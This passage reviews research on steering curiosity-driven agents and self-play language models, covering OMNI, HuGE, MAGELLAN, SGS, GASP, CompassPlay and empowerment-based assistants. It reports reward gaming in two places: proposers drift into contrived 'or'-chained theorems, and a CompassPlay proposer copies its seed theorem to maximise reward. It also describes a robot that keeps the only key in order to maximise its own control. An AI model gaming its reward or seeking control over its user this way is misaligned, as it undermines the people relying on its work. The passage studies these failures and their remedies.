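The variant with synonyms is the most useful for judging when OMNI will fail. The researchers added tasks such as "gather wood", which have the same success condition as "collect wood". GPT-3 labelled these as boring, as most people would. But the agent didn't know English and received each instruction as an arbitrary set of words, so it had to learn separately what "gather" meant. With OMNI, the agent learned 307 tasks, only slightly more than the 302 it learned with learning progress alone. It learned 389 with a handmade list that counted synonyms as interesting, and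 393 with OMNI when the researchers told GPT-3 that the agent didn't understand language.

In that test, GPT-3 was right that people would find the synonyms repetitive, but it was wrong about the learner. A judge of practice goals needs to know both what the user wants and what the agent can't yet do. The owner of a kitchen robot might make the same mistake by dismissing "pick up a wet plate" as a repeat of "pick up a plate", although a wet plate needs a different grip.

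### What a wrong label costs

Suppose all 105 learnable Crafter tasks show the same learning progress, and ignore the impossible ones. Without labels, the 15 interesting tasks get 15/105 of the practice, or 14%. Correct labels multiply the weight of the other 90 tasks by 0.001, so the interesting tasks get 15 / (15 + 90 × 0.001) of the practice, or over 99%.

If the judge wrongly labels one of the 15 as boring, the agent practises it with probability 0.001 / (14 + 91 × 0.001), or about once in 14,000 attempts. With the correct label, it would be about once in 15. Gentler factors have these effects:

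| Weight of a boring task | Practice spent on interesting tasks, if all labels are correct | How often the agent practises one mislabelled useful task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 1 in 105 attempts |
| 0.1 | 63% | 1 in 231 |
| 0.01 | 94% | 1 in 1,491 |
| 0.001 | 99.4% | 1 in 14,091 |

Lowering the factor from 0.01 to 0.001 adds only 5 percentage points of relevant practice, but an interesting task mislabelled as boring then gets less than a ninth of the practice it would get at 0.01. With 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones, 0.01 seems the better choice unless the judge is nearly perfect. If the list contained a million trivial tasks instead, the interesting ones would get less than 2% of the practice even at 0.001. The right factor depends on how many boring tasks there are and how often the judge is wrong. As in the skill-discovery experiments, a small positive weight is safer than a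 weight of zero.

OMNI has some protection against lasting mistakes. The program regularly tests every task, including those the agent doesn't practise, and sorts them again each time. A label that depends on the agent's current skills can therefore change, but a consistent misunderstanding, as with the synonyms, recurs each round.

### Crediting a task for what it leads to

Several later projects let language models invent the goals as well as select them. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends OMNI to environments written as code. *Autotelic LLM-Based Exploration for Goal-Conditioned RL* (Pourcel, Carta and colleagues, 2024) has a language model write each goal as a reward program. In preliminary experiments, a higher proportion of the goals generated this way were learnable than with an adapted version of *OMNI-EPIC*.

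The most recent successor returns to the problem of choosing from a fixed list. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, worked out when it is optimal to practise the task with the greatest expected progress. Three conditions together are sufficient:

- All tasks matter equally to the user.
- Practising one task has no immediate effect on performance at others.
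- Practice now doesn't change how much the agent can learn later.

Steering is needed because the first condition is false. If only that condition fails, multiplying each task's expected progress by its importance, w, corrects for it. The other two conditions fail whenever some tasks are stepping stones to others, as gripping forks is to gripping plates. Pappalardo and colleagues point out that methods like OMNI evaluate each task individually and don't model how practising one affects the others.

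Before training starts, their method asks a language model which tasks would help with which others, and how strongly on a scale from 0 to 1. The answers form a network of links. The downstream value of a task m is then

D(m) = sum over unsolved tasks t of w(t) × strength of the best path from m to t

where the strength of a path is the product of its links, reduced by a further factor for each link. The task's score is

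score(m) = LP(m) × [w(m) + α · D(m)]

where α sets how much downstream value counts. The real method also rescales w and D to make them comparable.

In the kitchen, let "plate in the rack" have an importance of 1 and everything else 0. Suppose the language model rates the link from gripping a fork to lifting a plate at 0.8, and the link from lifting a plate to racking it at 0.9. With a further factor of 0.9 per link, gripping a fork has a downstream value of 0.9² × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.58. Channel 7 leads to nothing the user wants, so its value is 0. While the robot always fails to rack plates, that task has no learning progress and a score of 0, so the robot practises gripping the fork instead. Once it can rack plates, the downstream value of gripping a fork drops to 0.

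The method also has the language model estimate whether practising a task directly is likely to produce progress yet. This helps with tasks at which the agent has never succeeded, because the two averages don't distinguish between them.

The researchers tested the method on 256 goals in Craftax, each described in words. It helped most when the user cared about a single target. On some targets, the agent made substantial progress where an agent guided by learning progress alone had made little or none. When all 256 goals counted, the gains were modest for an agent limited to basic actions and larger for one that could reuse learned behaviours.

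This approach suits an owner who can name an important task but can't list everything that leads to it. It depends on the language model's knowledge of which tasks help with others, which is likely to be better for a well-known type of game than for an unusual kitchen. The language model answers only once, before training, and the network leaves out harmful effects, such as practice on one task making the agent worse at another.

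### Choosing where to explore from

A person can also steer the agent without labelling any tasks. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) presents Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), a method for a user who knows the desired end state but not how the robot should get there. A person sees two states that the robot has reached and picks the one closer to the goal. These choices train a network to estimate the distance d(s, g) from any state s to the goal g, using the same model of paired comparisons as HaSD.

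HaSD would turn such estimates into a reward. HuGE uses them only to decide where the next exploration starts:

1. The program picks a state that the robot has already reached, with a probability proportional to exp(−α · d(s, g)).
2. The robot returns to that state using its current policy.
3. From there, it takes random actions for a while, which may lead to new states.
4. The program stores what happened and trains the policy on it.

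Here α sets how much the program trusts the estimated distances. At 0, it picks all stored states equally often.

The training in step 4 uses hindsight relabelling, which treats whatever state the robot reached as if it had been the goal, so even a failed attempt is a correct example of how to reach some state. The policy learns to repeat the action the robot took in a given situation when the goal is the state that followed. This training doesn't use the person's answers.

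This separation is why wrong answers slow the robot down without teaching it the wrong behaviour. Suppose the robot has reached three states with estimated distances of 1, 2 and 4, and α is 1. The program picks them with probabilities of 71%, 26% and 4%. If people's answers are so poor that they swap the estimates for the best and worst states, the robot starts from the best one only 4% of the time. It needs about 20 times as many attempts to get the same number of starts from there, but everything it learns from those attempts is still correct. If the same estimates served as a reward, the behaviour with the highest reward would be to go to the wrong state and stay there.

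This protection is weaker with a large α, because a badly misjudged state might not be sampled during the robot's working life. HuGE also can't correct a wrong goal. If the user's picture of the end state shows the dishwasher loaded but the door open, the robot will learn to leave the door open.

Torne and colleagues tested HuGE on six simulated tasks: two mazes, pushing a puck around walls, stacking blocks, building a small castle, and opening two cabinets and a microwave in a set order. A program supplied the comparisons. HuGE eventually did as well as a version that always chose the best starting point. It also did better than exploring without direction, relying on hindsight relabelling alone, or training on a reward learned from the comparisons. When the researchers made many of the comparisons wrong, the robot took longer but still learned the task.

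For the simulated kitchen, 109 people in 13 countries then each spent about two minutes making comparisons, 2,678 in total. The robot learned better from these than from the program's answers. The volunteers knew people working on the project but were not experts, and they could answer at any time of day while training continued.

HuGE trained a real robot arm from camera images. Learning to pick up and place objects took about 130 comparisons and 20 to 30 hours, and learning to draw the letter U took 150 comparisons and about 6 hours. Both experiments began with five imperfect demonstrations because starting from nothing would have taken too long, so the comparisons account for only part of the results.

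Two minutes of occasional clicking is a realistic amount to ask of a household robot's owner, and because HuGE tolerates mistakes, the whole family can help. But HuGE concentrates exploration on one end state at a time, so it is better suited to an owner who wants the dishes cleared than to one who wants a robot prepared for many different tasks.

### Predicting progress on goals nobody has tried

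OMNI's program tests the agent on every task, which is practical for a thousand tasks. With 25,000 goals, a single round of ten tests per goal would take 250,000 attempts. Recording only the results of normal practice requires no extra attempts, but it provides no information about goals the agent hasn't tried.

Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, have the agent predict its own success instead. Their agent is a small language model that reads a goal and a description of the scene and chooses actions. A second copy of the same model, trained separately, reads the goal and the starting scene and estimates the chance of success, C(g), by learning from recent attempts. The program also keeps older versions of this predictor, and computes learning progress as

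LP(g) = |C_now(g) − C_old(g)|

Suppose the agent has just learned to grow carrots from seed. Training the model on those successes also raises the predicted chance that the agent can grow tomatoes, because the model represents similar goals in similar ways. If the old version of the model puts that chance at 0.2 and the new one at 0.6, the estimated progress is 0.4, even if the agent has never tried to grow a tomato. At first, the agent picks all its goals at random. Later, it picks goals at random 20% of the time and otherwise in proportion to their estimated progress.

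The test environment, Little-Zoo, is a world described in text. The agent can grasp objects, water seeds to grow plants, feed plants to young herbivores, and feed grown herbivores to young carnivores. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible, often because something necessary was missing from the scene. Another 16% required only grasping an object, and 0.1% involved growing a carnivore, which takes at least ten actions in the right order.

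Over eight runs of 500,000 attempts each, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert help that reached a success rate of at least 90% in every category. A method that received the categories from experts, including one for all the impossible goals, learned faster. On goals outside the training set, MAGELLAN's predictions were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 with expert categories and 0.53 for a method that only recorded practice results. MAGELLAN was least accurate on carnivores, where it overestimated how well the agent could handle unfamiliar goals.

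The researchers also replaced all the goals at various points during training. When they did this while the agent was learning to grow carnivores, MAGELLAN identified similar goals in the new set and continued almost as before. When the agent wasn't making progress on any goal, the predictions didn't help, and it had to find the next learnable ones by trying goals at random. Gaven and colleagues used a small model in a carefully controlled world and advise against applying their findings to open-ended learning in the real world.

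MAGELLAN does not account for relevance, since its objective is the highest average success over all goals, weighted equally. It learns to ignore a goal like growing a desk because that is impossible, but if the agent could learn to put 10,000 arrangements of cutlery in a drawer, MAGELLAN would direct it to practise them. It would be easy to multiply the estimated progress by an importance weight, as Pappalardo and colleagues do. The two methods would complement each other, since MAGELLAN can estimate progress across a very long list of goals and the weight would favour progress on the important ones. Without such a weight, better estimates of progress only make the agent more efficient at learning whatever is on the list.

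### How the list of goals steers the agent

The way an agent describes its goals favours some kinds of behaviour over others, even without a relevance judge. Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, trained agents in small grid worlds on goals they found themselves, selected to be neither too easy nor too hard. A goal was a count of each kind of object in one version, and the exact layout of the grid, including the agent's position, in the other. An agent can reach a new layout just by walking to another square, but it has to act on the objects to change their counts.

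Pappalardo then gave the agents new tasks and 20 episodes in which to adapt. On a task that required unlocking a door, agents trained on object counts earned an average reward of 0.75, against 0.02 for those trained on layouts. When the task was to cross a large empty room, the agents trained on layouts did better, earning 0.53 against 0.23. There were only four runs of each, and the results for the empty room varied a lot.

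If the kitchen robot's goals are positions of its gripper, it can set itself thousands of learnable goals without touching a plate. A judge can reduce the weight of those goals, but it can't select "plate in the rack" if the robot can't represent that goal. The owner should therefore check that the robot can represent the chores as goals before adjusting how often it practises each one.

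## Steering language models that write their own practice problems

Language models can set themselves a far wider range of goals than the kitchen robot can, because they can write their own practice problems in words or code. They have no fixed list of goals to reweight, so the person steering the model has to influence which problems it writes.

### Practice at the edge of ability

In self-play training, one language model usually acts as both a proposer, which writes problems, and a solver, which attempts them. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) studies a well-known example, the Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), which practises on short Python programs. The solver must predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or work out the program from examples. Running the code shows whether the answer is right.

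The solver tries each problem several times. If it succeeds in a share p of its attempts, AZR's proposer earns

r = 1 − p, if 0 < p < 1

and nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails. R-Zero, a similar system for maths questions, has no program to check the answers. It treats the solver's most common answer as correct, and its proposer earns most when half of the attempts agree on that answer.

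Both rewards are competence signals because they depend on what the solver can currently do. They also favour problems it can learn from. In the usual training method, the solver learns by comparing its attempts at the same problem. If all eight attempts fail, or all succeed, none is better than the others and the solver learns nothing. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of passing. It is 0 when the solver always fails or always passes, and highest at p = 0.5. As the solver improves, the proposer earns less for familiar problems and has to write harder ones. Chae and colleagues confirmed that AZR's problems became harder during training.

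But a success rate is a weaker signal than learning progress because it doesn't measure improvement. A solver might get long multiplications right half the time because of random slips, and those problems would keep earning a reward even if it never improved. Like the other curiosity signals, the success rate doesn't depend on what the user wants, and adjusting the target difficulty is unlikely to fix this. When Chae and colleagues changed AZR's reward to peak at a success rate of 50%, final accuracy fell by 2%.

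### How the problems drift

Without a target, the proposer tends to repeat itself. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model with R-Zero, and the model's average score on seven maths tests rose from 42.6 to 49.1 in three rounds, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth. Over the same run, the share of new questions that GPT-4o judged to be duplicates of earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%.

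R-Zero already penalized repetition, but it compared only the wording of questions within the current batch. The proposer could therefore repeat questions from earlier rounds or reuse the same problem with a different story. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits, for example, may need exactly the same steps as one about cars and wheels. Li and colleagues' method translates each question into a short program that leaves out the story, then compares it with the programs for all earlier questions. With this change, scores kept rising for all five rounds and reached 52.6, but the duplicate rate fell only from 59% to 53%.

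The problems can also become contrived. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) worked with theorems in Lean, a language in which a program can check every proof. In one experiment, the proposer saw an unsolved theorem and wrote a related one, but its reward depended only on the solver's success rate. After about four million attempts, the proposer started writing statements with long strings of alternatives joined by "or". These eventually made up more than 80% of its output, compared with less than 10% of the original theorems, and their conclusions were almost ten times as long. Such a statement can be hard to untangle but can be proved through any one of its alternatives, which probably explains how it earned a reward. The solver had more usable practice problems than before but proved fewer of the original theorems.

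Training the proposer doesn't always reduce variety. In an arithmetic test in *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), a proposer that kept learning wrote more varied problems than a fixed model that wrote 6,400 in advance. The problems also need filtering before the solver trains on them, whatever the reward. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) found that removing the filter led to irreversible collapse under every reward design tested.

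### A judge for relevance and plainness

Bailey and colleagues' remedy, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), adds a third role, the Guide. All three roles start from the same model. Each round has four steps:

1. For every target theorem that the solver hasn't yet proved, the proposer writes a simpler, related theorem.
2. The solver attempts each target and each new theorem eight times, and Lean checks the proofs.
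3. The Guide scores the new theorems for relevance to their targets and for how plainly they are stated.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs of problems that it solved in at most half of its attempts. The proposer trains on the reward r = r_solve × r_guide.

Here r_solve is 1 − p, or 0 if the solver found no proof or the problem was among the easiest 30% of the batch. The Guide's part is

r_guide = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

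where relevance runs from 0 to 5 and complexity from 0 to 4, and redundancy is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary assumptions. If complexity is 3 or 4, the whole score is 0. A plain theorem with a relevance of 4 that the solver proves in two of eight attempts therefore earns 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. A tangle of unrelated alternatives earns nothing, however well its difficulty suits the solver.

The researchers tested SGS on 3,323 theorems, using a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on Lean proofs. They compared it with their best version of ordinary reinforcement learning, which practised only on the target theorems. SGS proved more theorems in fewer than 80 rounds than they estimate the ordinary method ever would, and they estimate that SGS's own limit is 7% higher than the ordinary method's. SGS also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that the ordinary method never solved, though it made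 about twice as many attempts in total.

After 200 rounds, the small model had proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter version did at pass@4 (four attempts per theorem). The comparison is useful but unequal, because the small model had trained on these theorems, could attempt each one up to 1,600 times, and got credit for any it proved even once. Targeted practice made up for its size on a fixed list of problems, but the small model may not be better at proving new ones.

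Bailey and colleagues also removed parts of the method to find out which ones mattered:

- Without the Guide, the estimated ceiling fell from 67.1% to 65.5%. That is a small difference, since the estimates themselves vary by about 1.1%, but the full method was ahead throughout training.
- With a proposer that never learned, the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem it wrote and ran out of useful practice. The result was worse than without the Guide but still better than ordinary training.
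- With neither a Guide nor a target to work from, the proposer wrote plenty of difficult problems, and the solver did no better than with ordinary training.

Showing the proposer a target thus accounts for most of the gain, while the Guide keeps the problems from getting worse over a long run. The researchers refined the Guide's instructions during a long trial by reading the problems and adding rules against the flaws they found. A new subject would probably need the same work.

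The solver also has to keep exploring. When it was trained with a different method, its answers to each problem became nearly identical, so it solved most problems on every attempt or on none. The proposer then received almost no reward and couldn't learn, and SGS lost its advantage over ordinary training.

### From a goalpost to an easier problem and back

Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026), in *GASP*, also steer with unsolved problems, but without a judge. From 601 programming problems, they selected 146 "goalposts" that their model failed in all of 100 attempts, even after several runs of ordinary training. The proposer then works in two steps:

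1. It sees a goalpost and writes an easier version, the "lemma". The program accepts the lemma if the solver succeeds in 30% to 70% of its attempts.
2. It sees the lemma, but no longer the goalpost, and writes a harder version, the "lift". The accepted range is now 10% to 50%.

The rewards within these ranges are

r_lemma = [4p(1 − p)]⁵

r_lift = 10p((1 − p)/0.9)⁹

A problem that the solver gets right half the time earns 1 as a lemma but only about 0.03 as a lift. Lifts earn the most at a 10% success rate. In the second step, Jana and colleagues hide the goalpost from the proposer so that it raises the difficulty gradually instead of copying the goalpost's surface details. The program also rejects problems too similar to earlier ones. Without this check, variety collapsed in some runs.

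They tested the trained models on 216 newer problems:

| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 29.7% |
| AZR, without goalposts | 17.5% | 31.2% |
| GASP | 18.3% | 33.7% |
| Ordinary training on real problems | 18.9% | 33.1% |
| GASP and real problems | 19.9% | 34.5% |

GASP's lead of 2.5 percentage points over AZR within 20 attempts is approximate, because the researchers chose the checkpoint from each GASP run that scored best on these same problems and had only one published AZR model for comparison.

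Across three runs, GASP solved 11 of the 146 goalposts at least once, while AZR solved none. AZR's zero means little, because the researchers had already used an AZR-trained model to remove problems it could solve. GASP's 11 solutions still have some value, because many ordinary training runs had failed to find them. However, the model solved these problems only intermittently during training, so it hadn't mastered them.

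Jana and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from rejecting near-duplicates, their method doesn't check whether a lemma or lift leads toward its goalpost. In one of their examples, the goalpost is about a man in iron armour who walks across a grid with magnets and gets stuck on any square next to one. The lemma asks for the largest connected open area in a maze, and the lift adds diagonal connections and more complicated walls. The lift is harder than the lemma, but neither includes the goalpost's unusual feature, squares that one can enter but never leave. A judge like SGS's Guide might have detected this omission, and the researchers suggest adding one.

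*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov et al., 2026) uses a proposer to write practice problems for a single target, the question the user has asked, and trains the solver on them before it answers. This raised the share of correct answers on hard programming problems by 35 percentage points, without any way to check answers to the target itself. But it made almost no difference on targets that the model had originally solved in 10% of attempts or fewer. SGS and GASP also solved only small fractions of very hard problems, which fits a pattern where stepping stones help most when the model can already solve the target some of the time.

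Chae and colleagues go further and argue that self-play can't lead a model to solutions the original model had no chance of producing. GASP's 11 goalposts don't refute this, because a model can fail 100 times and still have a small chance of success.

### Estimating whether practice will help

The most direct way to test a practice problem would be to train a copy of the solver on it and see whether the copy gets better at the target. An earlier method, SOAR, does this for groups of problems, but it takes a lot of compute. *CompassPlay* (2026) instead estimates the effect of each problem without training a copy.

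The estimate uses gradients. A gradient describes how a model's error would change if each of its weights increased slightly, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let g be the gradient for a practice problem with a correct solution, and g_ref the gradient for reference problems that represent what the user wants. A small training step of size η on the practice problem then lowers the error on the reference problems by approximately

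η (g · g_ref)

This is a forecast of learning progress on the user's own problems. A practice problem with a large gradient can inflate the forecast, however, so the proposer's reward uses only the angle between the two:

r = (g · g_ref) / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖)

Suppose the model had only two weights and g_ref were (1, 0). A practice problem with the gradient (3, 4) would have a dot product of 3 with g_ref, and one with the gradient (2, 0) would have a dot product of 2. The first problem would score higher on this measure even though it would mostly change the weight that doesn't matter. Their rewards would be 0.6 and 1, so the problem whose gradient points in the same direction as g_ref would get the higher reward.

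In a programming experiment, the references were 32 maths problems that the proposer never saw, and the practice problems were still Python tasks. Over three runs, CompassPlay averaged 58.4% on coding tests, compared with 56.9% for AZR, and 50.4% on maths tests, compared with 47.7% for AZR. The maths scores varied by almost three points between runs, so the maths gain is uncertain.

Computing the gradients made each step take over a third longer. When each method had run for 69 GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for an hour is one GPU-hour), CompassPlay's lead had shrunk to about one point on coding and less than that on maths. It still used far less compute than testing problems directly. 200 steps took 95 GPU-hours, while 20 steps of a reimplemented SOAR took 109.

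### When the proposer copies its target

The second experiment used SGS's theorems and a different kind of reference, the solver's own proof of a theorem. The proposer was shown that theorem, called the "seed". A copy of the seed has almost the same proof, so it produces almost the same gradient and earns a reward close to the maximum of 1. By round 39, 77.5% of the problems eligible for a reward were the seed with only the names changed, and by round 75, 96% were near copies. When the reward depended on difficulty alone, copying fell below 1% by round 40.

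This is the clearest case of relevance pressure destroying variety, because it happens even when relevance is judged correctly (a theorem is relevant to itself). Similarly, a kitchen robot rewarded for how closely each new goal resembled racking a particular plate would keep racking that plate.

SGS also shows the proposer a target, but it protects better against copying. Its Guide gives renamed copies a relevance of 0, although a plainly stated copy could still score 3 out of 8. More importantly, its targets are unsolved, so the solver will usually fail on a copy too, and the proposer will earn nothing. CompassPlay's seeds were problems the solver could already prove, so copies often passed the difficulty test.

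The remedy was to multiply the reward by novelty:

r = cosine × (1 − overlap)

where overlap is the number of distinct words and symbols that the new theorem and its seed share, divided by the number that appear in either. A copy with a cosine of 0.99 and an overlap of 0.9 earns about 0.1, while a related theorem with a cosine of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.4 earns 0.3. From round 60 to round 150, near copies stayed below 0.5%.

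| Proposer's reward | Near copies at round 115 | Targets solved, compared with a difficulty reward |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment only | 71.2% | +3.1 |
| Novelty only | 0% | −7.9 |
| Alignment × novelty | 0% | +13.6 |

The last column is an average over rounds 15 to 115. Novelty alone did worse than difficulty, so variety without direction didn't help here. Surprisingly, the copying proposer didn't reduce the number of targets solved, probably because the solver also kept attempting the targets. Copying would do more harm to a user who relied entirely on the practice problems.

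With the combined reward, the solver took 93 rounds to solve as many theorems as it did in 150 rounds with the difficulty reward. This took 40% fewer GPU-hours (2,787 instead of 4,652). By round 150, the solver had solved 2,031 of the 3,323 theorems with the combined reward, barely more than the 2,010 it solved with the difficulty reward. *CompassPlay* reports only one run per method, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

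Like R-Zero's repetition penalty, the novelty factor compares wording, so it can miss copies that have been reworded. A thoroughly reworded copy could have a cosine of 0.95 and an overlap of 0.4, which would give it a score of 0.57, almost twice that of the related theorem. The reported copy rate uses the same overlap measure, so it would miss this copy too. Comparing the underlying steps, as Li and colleagues do, would be a sensible addition.

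Hiding the references, as in the programming experiment, prevents the proposer from copying them. But showing a proposer examples isn't harmful in itself. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) varies the examples it shows to stop the proposer from repeating a few structures. The proposer has an incentive to copy when it is shown a target that the solver can handle and gets more reward for resembling it.

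### Whether this is curiosity

A proposer that never repeats itself still may not be curious. According to *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, a curious agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions, improves those predictions from what it observes, chooses actions that should improve them further, and keeps what it has learned. One method the paper criticises gives a language model a bonus for responses to which the model assigns low probability. The bonus encourages variety, but it doesn't depend on how anything outside the model behaves.

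This objection applies most directly to *G-Zero* (2026), whose proposer writes questions with hints and earns a reward when a hint changes the model's own response. A long-winded hint can change the response without teaching anything, so the method needs penalties for length and repetition. The objection also applies to R-Zero, which uses agreement among the solver's answers instead of an outside check. The novelty terms in R-Diverse and CompassPlay compare generated problems with other text, so they can prevent repetition but can't show that the model has discovered anything.

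SGS, GASP and CompassPlay are in a stronger position because Lean or Python checks whether an attempt succeeds, but they still don't meet the definition. None of them trains a component to predict how the environment will respond, and they learn between rounds of training instead of while the model works on a task. CompassPlay comes closest because it selects problems by the improvement they should bring, but that improvement is in solving problems, and people chose the references.

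The definition is strict, and researchers who count competence progress as curiosity would define it differently. SENSEI meets its main conditions because its world model learns from the agent's own interactions. WorldLLM also meets them because it keeps written hypotheses about its environment and revises them after new observations.

How much a language model can learn from problems it writes itself depends on what it is practising. Lean's checker determines whether a proof is correct, so a solver can learn a great deal from its own theorems. Kitchen tasks have no such checker. A model could write ten thousand different exercises about loading a dishwasher and grade its own answers without learning that the latch on a particular dishwasher sticks.

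## Steering by empowerment: the agent's control and the user's

Most of the steering so far depends on somebody saying what is relevant, through ratings, labels, lists of goals or unsolved problems. Empowerment, the measure of control over what happens next, offers a way to steer a robot that has none of this information, provided that the designer computes it for the user instead of the robot:

r = max over p(a_user) of I(A_user; S′ | s)

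The robot now earns reward for creating situations in which the user's choices strongly affect what happens next, whatever the user chooses.

### One door and one key

Suppose a flat has eight rooms, and a locked door separates the kitchen and hall from the other six. The owner is in the kitchen, and the robot has the only key. Without noise, the owner's empowerment is log₂ of the number of rooms they can end up in, so it rises from 1 bit (2 rooms) to 3 bits (8 rooms) when the robot unlocks the door. The robot earns the extra 2 bits without knowing which room the owner wants.

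The robot's own control leads to a different choice. Whoever has the key can end up in any of the eight rooms with the door either locked or unlocked, which makes 16 outcomes, or 4 bits. If each of them leaves the door alone while the other acts, the figures are:

| What the robot does | Owner's outcomes | Owner's control | Robot's outcomes | Robot's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the door locked and keeps the key | 2 | 1 bit | 16 | 4 bits |
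| Unlocks the door and keeps the key | 8 | 3 bits | 16 | 4 bits |
| Unlocks the door and hands over the key | 16 | 4 bits | 8 | 3 bits |

A robot that maximises its own control keeps the key, because it gains nothing by unlocking the door and loses a bit of control by giving up the key. If it maximised the owner's control instead, it would hand the key over.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, tested a similar situation in a grid world. A locked door blocked a simulated person's way, and the robot's reward was a related measure of how many squares the person could reach. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, though it had no information about which square the person wanted to reach. The world was small enough for the program to store a separate value for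 every situation, so the experiment provides little evidence about larger worlds.

### Compared with guessing the goal

The usual alternative is to infer the user's goal from the user's actions. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) explains that the robot in this approach considers a limited set of plausible goals and assumes the true one is among them, so the choice of which goals to include is critical.

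*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) measured what happens when an assistant's set of possible goals leaves out the true one. Heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in the centre of a grid, and the assistant could move them. When the assistant considered only two goals and one was correct, the person always reached it, in 2.6 steps on average. When neither was correct, the success rate fell to 55%. The rate was 50% when the assistant treated every square as a possible goal. The assistant sometimes put a block on the true goal, and the person then waited next to it, which gave the assistant no further clues.

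When the assistant maximised the person's empowerment, the person succeeded in all 100 trials but needed 4.8 steps on average. The help was slower but more reliable because the assistant did not guess the person's goal.

An agent can maximise a person's empowerment without opening every door. In another of the paper's examples, one door is too small for the person and another leads to a place they can already reach, so opening either adds nothing to their control.

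### Estimating the user's influence from experience

A program can count outcomes in a small grid but not in a kitchen. Du and colleagues used a faster substitute, the variety of final states in random simulations, in a study where real people steered a simulated lunar lander. This substitute raised people's success rate, but it doesn't work well in more complicated environments.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead learn the user's influence from experience. Their method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), maximises

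E = expected sum over t of γᵗ · I(a_user; s⁺ | s), measured at step t

where s⁺ is the state at a randomly chosen later moment, with nearer moments more likely. They call this effective empowerment because it depends on how the user actually behaves. Ordinary empowerment depends on the behaviour that would have the most influence, even if no user would ever behave that way.

ESR trains three networks, each of which produces a list of numbers:

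- φ(s, a_robot, a_user) summarises the present state and both actions.
- φ′(s, a_robot) does the same without the user's action.
- ψ(s⁺) summarises a later state.

Training makes the first two summaries match the state that really followed better than they match states from other moments. The robot's reward is then

r = (φ − φ′) · ψ(s⁺) ≈ log [ P(s⁺ | s, a_robot, a_user) / P(s⁺ | s, a_robot) ]

plus a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. Suppose that when the owner reaches for a cup, coffee is ready a minute later 80% of the time. Averaged over everything the owner might have done, the figure is 20%. In bits, the reward for that outcome is log₂(0.8 / 0.2) = 2. If the robot makes coffee every morning whatever the owner does, the two probabilities are equal and the reward is 0. ESR thus rewards a robot for responding to its user, and not for doing chores unasked.

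Myers and colleagues also prove that, for long enough horizons,

√E ≤ (β/e) · J

where J is the user's average reward and β measures how consistently the user chooses better actions. A large E therefore guarantees a certain average reward. But the average is over all possible rewards, weighted evenly, and the proof assumes that the user can eventually reach every state. It promises nothing to an owner with one particular wish.

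In the grid world with two blocks, ESR eventually matched the method from *AvE*, though it learned more slowly. With more blocks, up to ten, ESR did clearly better, and the *AvE* method did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

The researchers then used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. A program trained to imitate human players took the user's part. These are the average scores in three kitchens:

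| Kitchen | ESR | Inferring the user's reward | *AvE* | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The random assistant did about as well as reward inference in two kitchens and much better in the third, so it is the stronger baseline. ESR scored 21% to 40% higher than the random assistant. In one recorded game, the ESR assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. Following the partner's lead gave the partner's choice more effect, though finishing the fuller pot might have been quicker.

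ESR has to observe the user's actions, which is easy in a game but harder in a home. It also learns by trial and error, and these experiments included no real people.

### Leaving the decisions to the person

People did take part in a test of coding assistants, which suggest the next piece of a program while someone types. These assistants often write too much. The programmer accepts a long block and then has to repair the part that was based on a wrong guess. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, present a method called Empower, which trains an assistant to write only what is predictable and leave the decisions to the programmer. It prepares each training example in three steps:

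1. It cuts a finished program at a random point.
2. A language model that can't see the programming problem estimates how likely the actual continuation is, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.
3. The method keeps the longest continuation with a total probability above 2^(−η), where η is a threshold that the designer sets.

The assistant then learns to write that continuation and stop. With η = 0.32, the product of the token probabilities has to stay above 80%. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, the product after each token is 0.98, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.42, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

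The uncertainty in the next token is an upper bound on empowerment, because the token can't provide more information about the program's future than its own uncertainty. If the token is almost certain, the programmer gives up very little influence by letting the assistant write it. But an unpredictable token may be an important design decision or just the name of a variable, so Empower stops at some points where there is nothing important to decide.

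In simulations on 554 programming problems, one language model played the programmer and a smaller one was the assistant. Empower led to the most solved problems with each of three assistants and two simulated programmers. Its lead ranged from 2 percentage points, which could be chance, to 11. This is the pair with the largest lead:

| Assistant | Problems solved | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
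| Trained with Empower | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| Untrained | 17.0% | 29.7% |
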